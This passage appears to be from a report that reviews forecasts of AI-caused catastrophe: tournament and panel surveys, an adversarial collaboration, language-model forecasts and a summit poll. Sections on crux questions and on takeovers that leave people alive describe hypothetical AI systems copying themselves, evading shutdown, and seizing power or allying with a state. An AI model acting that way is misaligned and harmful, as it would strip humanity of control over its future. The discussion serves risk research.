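The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates who were not in the tournament. Their median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2 percent, close to the experts' 3 percent. In a follow-up survey, the Institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of odds before asking again. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their estimate by filling in the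 X in "a 1-in-X chance".

The median for AI-caused extinction fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million.

This could happen because 1 looks like about the smallest normal answer on a percentage scale, so a person who thinks "very unlikely, but possible" writes 1 or 2. When the lightning and president examples are given for comparison, the same person answers with odds of one in millions. Most of these people probably had a verbal opinion but no particular number in mind, so the number they gave depended on how the question was presented.

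The Institute changed two things at once, the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The low odds could have acted as anchors, or people may associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections. To separate the two effects, the organisers would need to give some people the same examples as percentages (0.0003 percent for lightning) and others the odds format with only common events as examples.

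The researchers did not repeat the comparison with experts or superforecasters. In a comment under the announcement, a Forecasting Research Institute staff member, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The staff member expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities. The tournament data partly support this. The median probability of extinction by 2030 was 0.0001 percent (one in a million) among superforecasters and 0.02 percent (one in 5,000) among experts, so a percentage scale did not stop either group from giving answers well below 1 percent.

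Even a weak effect would matter, though. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' answer by a factor of eight, a tiny shift compared with the one among the graduates, their 3 percent would fall to about the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods for eliciting low probabilities as one of five research topics. Until someone has tested those methods on experts, modellers should be most suspicious of the answers for 2030, where the probabilities are smallest and a change of scale could alter them most.

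### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Critics of the tournament suggested that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other, and that many participants had not encountered the arguments about extinction caused by AI before. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a second attempt, which the Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people and one main question.

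The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had taken part in the tournament and put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. The organisers also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. They looked for these participants first through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project, and then through a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

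This exercise was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century could be decisive, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's position.

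The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning at least a million years with world output below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million.

| Probability of existential catastrophe (percent) | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.0000001 to 3 |
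| Sceptics, end | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.0001 to 2 |
| Concerned, start | 25 | 28.4 | 4 to 65 |
| Concerned, end | 20 | 23.8 | 2.4 to 55 |

The medians moved about five percentage points closer, almost entirely because six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to recent AI progress. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to talk about regulation. So some of this small convergence would probably have happened without the debate.

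Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the rest of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the people who held them. The sceptics weren't complacent either. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The sceptics' initial estimates ranged from one in a billion to 3 percent. A modeller who represents "the sceptical view" with a single input of 0.1 percent leaves out this range, which is much larger, as a ratio, than the gap between the two groups' medians.

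### Looking for a test by 2030

The organisers also wanted to find events that would soon settle some of the argument. Participants and staff suggested about 250, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their probability of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers calculated what that probability would be if the event didn't happen.

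A good question for this purpose is one whose answer would bring two people's forecasts closer together. Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 40 percent. Both think catastrophe is 90 percent likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1 percent likely otherwise. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1 percent and Bob at 44 percent. In 2030 they will know whether the growth happened, and their forecasts of catastrophe will almost match.

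One of the best questions the organisers found for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues paired sceptics with concerned participants and ranked the pairs by how much the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts of existential risk from AI. In the median pair, the forecasts were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the answer would on average reduce the gap to 21.48 points, or by about 5 percent.

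If METR did report those abilities, the median sceptic's probability of catastrophe would rise tenfold, but only to 1 percent. Sceptics also put the chance of such a report at 1 percent, while the concerned group put it at 25 percent. The gap could also shrink if 2030 passed without such a report, which would reassure the concerned group somewhat.

The 5 percent figure is less discouraging than it sounds. Under Carlsmith's rule for consistent forecasters, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 percent can give at most a 10 percent chance of ever raising it to 1 percent, so no question can be expected to move the sceptic very far. The participants also didn't say how they would react if several alarming events happened together. Still, the result shows that the two sides did not mainly disagree about the next few years.

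The median participant on each side wouldn't change their forecast if American economic growth averaged 4 percent a year to 2030, or if the US government required tests of AI systems before release. For each group, the most informative event with a 2030 deadline was a change of mind among people like themselves. Sceptics would respond most if the median superforecaster from the tournament moved to 5 percent or more, and the concerned would respond most if leading alignment researchers (who work on giving AI systems the intended goals) halved their estimates. This makes sense if people trust their peers' judgement, but it also means that eleven answers from one camp provide much less information than eleven independent opinions would.

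Modellers can't use the conditional forecasts as estimates of a policy's effect. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe is 9 percent if countries agree to and enforce a pause of at least six months in AI development by 2030, and about 22 percent if they don't. Rosenberg and colleagues think that most participants considered everything the event would tell them about the world. Governments that manage to enforce a global pause are probably also taking the danger seriously in other ways that would lower the risk. To estimate the effect of the pause alone, an organiser would have to ask people to hold everything else fixed.

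### The next thousand years

The two groups were much closer on longer-range questions. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned 40 percent, that AI would cause human extinction, halve the human population or leave people with very low well-being within the next thousand years.

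The two groups differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The organisers' question required AI to have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of humans had often been fatal for less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents.

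This makes 2100 an awkward cut-off. The sceptics place much of their probability after that year, so a model that stops in 2100 makes them seem to think AI is almost harmless. If AI progress is faster than they assumed, some of that later danger could fall within this century.

### Takeovers that leave people alive

The headline probabilities in the two studies are all for deaths or collapse. The question about AI displacing humans is the closest to takeover, but participants answered it with a year instead of a probability, and some of them would not have regarded the event as bad.

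One critic of the adversarial collaboration's definition of existential catastrophe estimated that it covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they expect from AI takeover. In the critic's typical scenario, the economy grows enormously because AI systems run it, and some people survive. The systems might kill hundreds of millions of people while seizing power and then leave the rest alone. They might also ally with a powerful country and gain influence until they no longer need the alliance, without ever having a reason to kill large numbers of people. Humanity permanently loses control of its future in both cases, but neither meets the definition because world output stays far above $1 trillion and the population far above one million.

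The organisers replied that they had wanted a broader definition, but after several interviews they couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether something like an "unrecoverable dystopia" had happened. Their concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute has since listed finding a better definition of takeover as an open problem. The critic suggested asking whether the AI systems in control had the power to kill or torture humans easily, even if they never did so.

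One of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so because they had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to takeover, so their forecast fell even though they had become more worried about takeover.

Modellers can't correct for this by multiplying the answers by four. That would turn the concerned group's 20 percent into an 80 percent chance of takeover, which few of them may believe. For the sceptics, four could be far too low. Two of their main arguments were that killing everyone is very hard and that people in remote places would survive, and tournament teams added that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. These are good arguments against extinction, but they hardly bear on takeover, because AI systems could control the world's governments and armies without killing people in remote places.

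The organisers checked whether the two groups disagreed only about whether anyone would survive. They asked for the probability that, before 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 32 percent among the concerned and 1 percent among the sceptics. The sceptics' figure is about eight times their final figure for existential catastrophe, so their estimate depends heavily on the threshold, but a wide gap between the groups remains. Neither group's estimate covers a takeover that kills few people.

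### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts on them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Four of the AI questions were about results on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025).

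| Result | Superforecasters (%) | Domain experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU score | 7.2 | 25 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters' median year for the Olympiad gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts on the Institute's later panel also underestimated AI's performance on a hard coding test.

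The four results favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters', but they all depend on how fast the field as a whole moved, much like the related test questions that Calleo studied. Multiplying the four ratios between the groups' probabilities gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this treats the results as independent, so the real evidence is far weaker. The strongest single result, the Olympiad, favours the experts by less than 4 to 1.

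The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts may simply expect all technology to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI.

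Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but the typical individual was no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These simple forecasts did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecast of no change would also be right about AI takeover until a takeover happened.

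### What the errors mean for 2100

The benchmark results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI. The superforecasters gave only a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Their risk figures for 2030 and 2050 depend heavily on those dates, so by their own reasoning the figures are probably too low.

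Mistakes about timing affect the figures for 2100 less. The superforecasters' conditional forecasts give a rough measure of the effect, since assuming AGI by 2070 raises their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent. That is a large increase, but the result is still a sixth of the experts' figure under the same assumption. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had already given powerful AI a 90 percent chance by 2100 and still put existential catastrophe at about 0.1 percent. Their main reasons were that people would respond to the danger and that killing everyone is hard, and better forecasts of benchmark scores wouldn't have changed those reasons.

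The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their long-range forecasts and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. This is a weak test, because only some of the 38 resolved questions concerned AI and none concerned how AI systems or governments behave in a crisis. Still, it gives a modeller no basis for choosing the experts' estimate of 3 percent over the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, or the reverse.

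For a model that assumes rapid AI progress, the estimates conditional on AGI by 2070 (1 percent from superforecasters and 6 percent from experts) are better inputs than the headline figures. The conditional estimates are probabilities of extinction, so a model of takeover also needs the probability that people lose control to AI but survive.

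## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The tournament's superforecasters last updated their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out, so those forecasts don't reflect later developments in AI. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer a survey roughly every month. In the ninth survey, or wave, the Institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

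### Who is on the panel

For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They drew up lists for four fields. The computer scientists were highly cited or had written top-rated conference papers, and many of the economists had published well-cited work on AI and technology. The industry list included contributors to leading AI models, and the policy list drew on research organisations such as Brookings and RAND. Invitees could also recommend others. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 company employees and 68 economists.

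Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part. Most of the public group had worked hard on one of the Institute's earlier studies, so they are probably more attentive than the average American.

The four lists eventually held about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people (7 percent) completed a survey. That is about half the response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, though LEAP takes far more of participants' time. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented, making up 28 percent of respondents but 14 percent of invitees, while employees of the top AI labs made up 8 percent of respondents and 18 percent of invitees.

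Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by raking, a standard polling method that adjusts each respondent's weight until the panel matches the invited group on traits such as age, experience and employer. The weights hardly changed the results. But raking can only correct for measured traits, and lab employees who agree to monthly surveys may still think differently from colleagues who decline.

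Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, about eight minutes per question, including time to write down reasons. That is more time than most AI Impacts respondents could have spent on a question about extinction, but far less than the 80 hours the median sceptic spent on the adversarial collaboration.

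### What repeated waves add

When the AI Impacts forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between two surveys, the organisers had to check whether a different mix of respondents explained the change. A panel largely avoids this problem because analysts can compare each person's new answer with their old one.

In Wave 8, in April and May 2026, panellists again estimated how important AI would be by 2040. They used a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

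The superforecasters' forecasts moved about twice as far, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median year for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters predicted slower progress than the experts on every AI benchmark question that has since resolved.

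Repeated surveys have their own weaknesses. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second waves, and if those who left held different views from those who stayed, the panel's median could shift without anyone changing their mind. The Institute also publishes results between waves, so panellists can see the others' answers before they respond again. This could help them correct mistakes, but it could also anchor them to earlier answers and make the group look more certain than it is.

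### Catastrophe in Wave 9

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10 percent of the human population at the start of that period. With today's population, that is more than 800 million deaths. Panellists gave separate probabilities for a catastrophe from any source and for one directly caused by AI.

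They answered the AI question under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table also gives the experts' medians without any assumption about progress, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

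| Expert median for an AI-caused catastrophe (percent) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08 | 1 | 2 |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The tournament used almost the same definition, and its AI experts gave 0.35, 5 and 12 percent for the same years. The LEAP experts' medians for 2050 and 2100 are less than half of those, although AI improved greatly between 2022 and 2026. The mix of experts is a likely reason. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, while people with ties to the movement carry about an eighth of the weight in LEAP. The 2030 figures are similar, but the tournament's covered eight years and LEAP's covers less than five, so the LEAP experts see more risk per year in the near term.

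Like the tournament's question, this one leaves out a takeover that kills few people, and it also counts deaths from the misuse of AI. (Wave 9 also had a question about democracies turning authoritarian, which is more relevant to power grabs.)

For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the experts' median was 10 percent with no assumption about AI progress and 15 percent if progress is rapid. Subtracting the AI figures leaves 5 percent in both cases. Subtracting medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests experts don't expect rapid AI progress to have much effect on the risk from nuclear war, natural pandemics and other dangers. The Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each person, and the median share was 67 percent under rapid progress and roughly 30 percent under slow progress.

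That share depends partly on what people count as an AI catastrophe, so two people could expect the same disasters and give different answers. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. If terrorists used a chatbot's advice to make a virus, the first group would be more likely to count the deaths under AI.

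### Smaller disasters, and the reasons people gave

Panellists thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70 percent and the public's was 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. For the experts, this implies roughly a 31 percent chance of such an event by 2035.

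The threshold is low enough that a single airliner crash could meet it. Panellists most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next most often from military systems. Most of these events would involve no attempt by AI to gain power, so the 62 percent is not the probability of a first step towards takeover.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever reach 10 percent of humanity. Some expected earlier, smaller disasters to act as warnings and lead to protective rules, which is close to what the superforecasters thought when they scored Carlsmith's premises. Someone with this view can expect a serious AI accident by 2050 and still put the probability of catastrophe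 at 1 percent without contradiction.

Experts differ widely on many of the panel's questions. Where panellists gave a range instead of a single number, Murphy and colleagues could separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty, and each accounted for about half of the total variation. They can't do this for catastrophe, because an expert's answer of 5 percent to a yes-or-no question already includes their uncertainty. A modeller therefore has to base the range of inputs on disagreement between experts, as with the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration.

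### What the gap between scenarios means

In the conditional forecasts, the experts' median for 2030 is about twelve times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. For 2050 and 2100, it is five times as high. The ratio probably shrinks because the scenarios describe only the years up to 2030. Under slow progress, AI is unlikely to become very dangerous by then, but progress could still speed up in the 2030s. The slow scenario's 2 percent for 2100 is therefore not an estimate of the risk from AI that stays weak all century.

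A modeller can't attribute the difference between 1 and 5 percent to faster progress alone, because the two worlds probably differ in other ways too. For the same reason, the concerned group's forecasts didn't measure the effect of a pause.

In 50 of 100 equally likely hypothetical worlds, governments are careless about AI, and the risk of catastrophe is 6 percent however fast AI improves. In the other 50, governments are careful, and the risk is 1 percent. Progress is rapid in 40 of the careless worlds but only 10 of the careful ones, because careful governments restrain companies. The average risk is then 5 percent in the rapid worlds and 2 percent in the slow ones. Speed doesn't affect the risk in this example, but rapid progress is evidence that governments were careless.

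Speed probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it. The panellists are right that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but the Forecasting Research Institute says only that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the added risk.

Conditional forecasts are safer to use for combining scenarios. If one person's answers are consistent, their overall probability is the average of their answers for each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is:

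F = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃,

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the chances of catastrophe in each. A modeller who disagrees with the experts about the speed of AI progress can keep their conditional forecasts and change the weights. To do that, it helps to know what weights the experts had in mind, and the panel's first attempt to find out went wrong.

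### The dispute over the progress scenarios

In Wave 1, in the summer of 2025, the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The rapid scenario included AI that writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Institute chose to have the panel judge which scenario had come true, so it asked panellists to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would pick each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress.

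The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow progress. Murphy and colleagues at first reported these answers as probabilities, which made it appear that experts gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected to the question on two grounds, the first of which was the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario describes considerable progress, and panellists had no slower option. Someone who expected AI to stall would still have to choose "slow" as the best match, so the 28 percent doesn't show how many experts thought the slow scenario would happen.

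The other objection was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panellist is certain that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case and that 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid. That panellist answers 23, even though they see no chance of a world that most people would call rapid. Another panellist thinks there is a 23 percent chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. The second panellist also answers 23 if they give the average share they expect, but answers 0 if they give the most likely share. The predicted share equals the probability only if the future panel is sure to be unanimous and right, and if everyone answers with the average share they expect.

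The Institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording in its report. The corrected version says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Even one of the panel's own forecasters admitted to having misunderstood the question while defending the survey online.

The question measured something other than the probability of rapid progress, so a modeller who wants that probability shouldn't use the 23 percent. Some defenders thought the error made little practical difference, because the slow scenario got only a modest share and answers to other questions supported the same conclusion. They may be right, but nobody can show that from the answers to this question.

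The Wave 9 medians can be used instead to put a rough upper limit on the chance experts gave to rapid progress. For 2050, the median risk is 5 percent in the rapid scenario, 1 percent in the slow one and 2 percent overall. If no scenario is safer than slow progress, the chance of rapid progress is at most 25 percent, since 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2. The same calculation gives limits of 24 percent for the 2030 figures and 38 percent for the 2100 ones. These limits are only a guide, because a rule that holds for each person's answers may not hold for the medians, but they suggest that in May 2026 the typical expert still thought rapid progress by 2030 was unlikely.

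### How the panel has done so far

Several of the panel's forecasts about AI progress already look too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent a few weeks after the survey closed, though the section had only 15 problems at the time, so the score meant five correct solutions.

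In Wave 8, panellists predicted METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human expert time, that AI completes 80 percent of the time. The longest time horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated how likely AI was to solve one of the others or substantially help to solve it. Their median estimates were 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved using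 AI.

Experts disagreed widely about this. For 2030, a quarter of them gave a probability of at least 50 percent, and another quarter gave 10 percent or less. Those with high forecasts often cited a statement by DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one of the problems. One expert with a low forecast quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Others thought the problems needed deep new concepts that AI at the time couldn't produce.

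One surprise at 10 percent doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since a tenth of events given that probability should happen. Some low forecasts also had little to do with AI. The prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, and many panellists thought this made an award by 2027 or even 2030 almost impossible, so their forecasts were partly about how slowly the Clay Institute would act. However, all three results show faster progress than the median expert expected. They are not independent tests, but the tournament's forecasts on AI benchmarks also underestimated progress.

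In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 percent chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it suggests that governments may intervene sooner than the experts thought. That would be a reason to lower estimates of the probability of catastrophe, while the faster progress is a reason to raise them.

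Modellers can use the conditional forecasts to allow for the errors about speed. If a modeller now gives rapid progress by 2030 a 50 percent chance and uses the slow-progress figure for all other scenarios, the probability of catastrophe by 2050 is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1, or 3 percent instead of 2. To get a risk above 5 percent, the modeller would have to reject the experts' median view of how dangerous rapid progress is, and benchmark scores and mathematical proofs provide little evidence about that danger.

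### Forecasts by language models

A panel of busy experts can't update its forecasts every time something happens. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by language models. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and a list of its main sources.

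The Institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, taking at most one from each model family. At launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline forecast is the median of the four models' forecasts. The table compares the models' forecasts from 10 September 2026 with the human experts' answers to a similar question in Wave 9.

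| Probability (percent) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe, AIRO | 0.47 | 6 | 12.3 |
| AI-caused catastrophe, LEAP experts | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Catastrophe from any cause, AIRO | 1.1 | 8.5 | 19 |
| Catastrophe from any cause, LEAP experts | not given | 4.2 | 10 |

For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the middle two forecasts must both lie between 4.5 and 7.5 percent, well above Opus 5's. With so few models, replacing one can move the headline figure noticeably. The Institute always uses the highest-scoring models, so a change on the dashboard could come from a new model as easily as from news about the world.

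Each model also predicts the best score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then estimates the risk conditional on a score higher or lower than expected. For a score at the 75th percentile of each model's own prediction, the forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The Institute also asks for the probability of AI-enabled human disempowerment, which is closer to takeover than any death toll is.

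The Forecasting Research Institute argues that AI models' forecasts deserve some trust because a model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. That is a good reason to trust the models on questions that resolve soon, but nobody knows whether their accuracy, or that of human forecasters, carries over to forecasts for 2100.

AIRO seems unlikely to be independent of the surveys, which would make it less useful to a modeller as a second opinion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gave 241 language models the undated extinction question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, word for word and without web access. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the human researchers.

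These models learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts would be. In their explanations, 18 percent referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect what people have written, including published polls, and how developers trained the models. Simple copying doesn't explain everything, since more expensive models gave higher risk estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. But price is only a rough guide to ability, and a more capable model's higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate.

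AIRO's models have even more opportunity to repeat human forecasts because they can search the web, where the LEAP and tournament results are easy to find. Their figures of 0.47, 6 and 12.3 percent are close to the 0.35, 5 and 12 percent that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. The similarity may be a coincidence, but a modeller who averaged AIRO with the surveys could be counting some of the same opinions twice. All four models also come from two companies, so they may share errors unrelated to the surveys.

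Kauk suggests testing whether models give the same answers when trained without published estimates, which would be expensive for a large model. The Institute could run a cheaper test by blocking pages that report such estimates from the models' searches and checking how much the forecasts change, although the training data would still include information about the older surveys.

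## Surveys of AI safety specialists and who gets asked

Few of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys had thought a great deal about the dangers of AI. AI safety specialists study those dangers professionally, which is a good reason to ask them for probabilities. But many of them took up the work because they were already worried, so their high estimates may partly reflect who joins the field.

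### The Summit on Existential Security

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a small summit for leading figures in AI safety and the study of other threats to humanity. Before the 2026 event, in February, the organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people let them publish their answers. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50, and nine people gave 70 percent or more. The lowest answer, 5 percent, matched the median among AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

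The question doesn't mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war and pandemics. One respondent thought extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and had in mind dangers such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. A modeller who used the 25 percent as a probability of AI takeover would be counting such disasters too.

Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if no humans like today's were around. Another excluded cases where people deliberately hand power to a successor, possibly an AI, that keeps many human values. A third put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their own time even now. A handover that people choose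 wouldn't normally count as a takeover, because it isn't against human wishes, though Growiec and Prettner would count it. It's also unclear from the wording whether a permanent dictatorship maintained by AI disempowers "humans" if a few of them are in charge.

Separate questions about takeover and extinction would have helped. In the online discussion of the results, one AI safety researcher put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent, and mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together these estimates imply about a 9 percent chance of extinction from a takeover in the next ten years. Someone with these views could look moderate or extremely worried, depending on which event the organisers asked about.

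The organisers asked about risk for only one date, but they also asked about AGI, defined as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median year for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033. If the hazard rate is constant, a 25 percent risk by 2100 implies a risk of only about 9 percent by 2050, which is probably too low for people who expect AGI so soon.

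### The guest list and the memos

One critic called the survey an echo chamber. The critic said the organisers invited people partly because they shared a cluster of views common in effective altruism, told them to read memos by some of the cluster's central figures, polled them, and presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

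The organisers acknowledged that the guests were selected for their views, as one would expect at an event about existential risk. They warned in their write-up that the sample probably leaned towards people already convinced the danger deserved attention.

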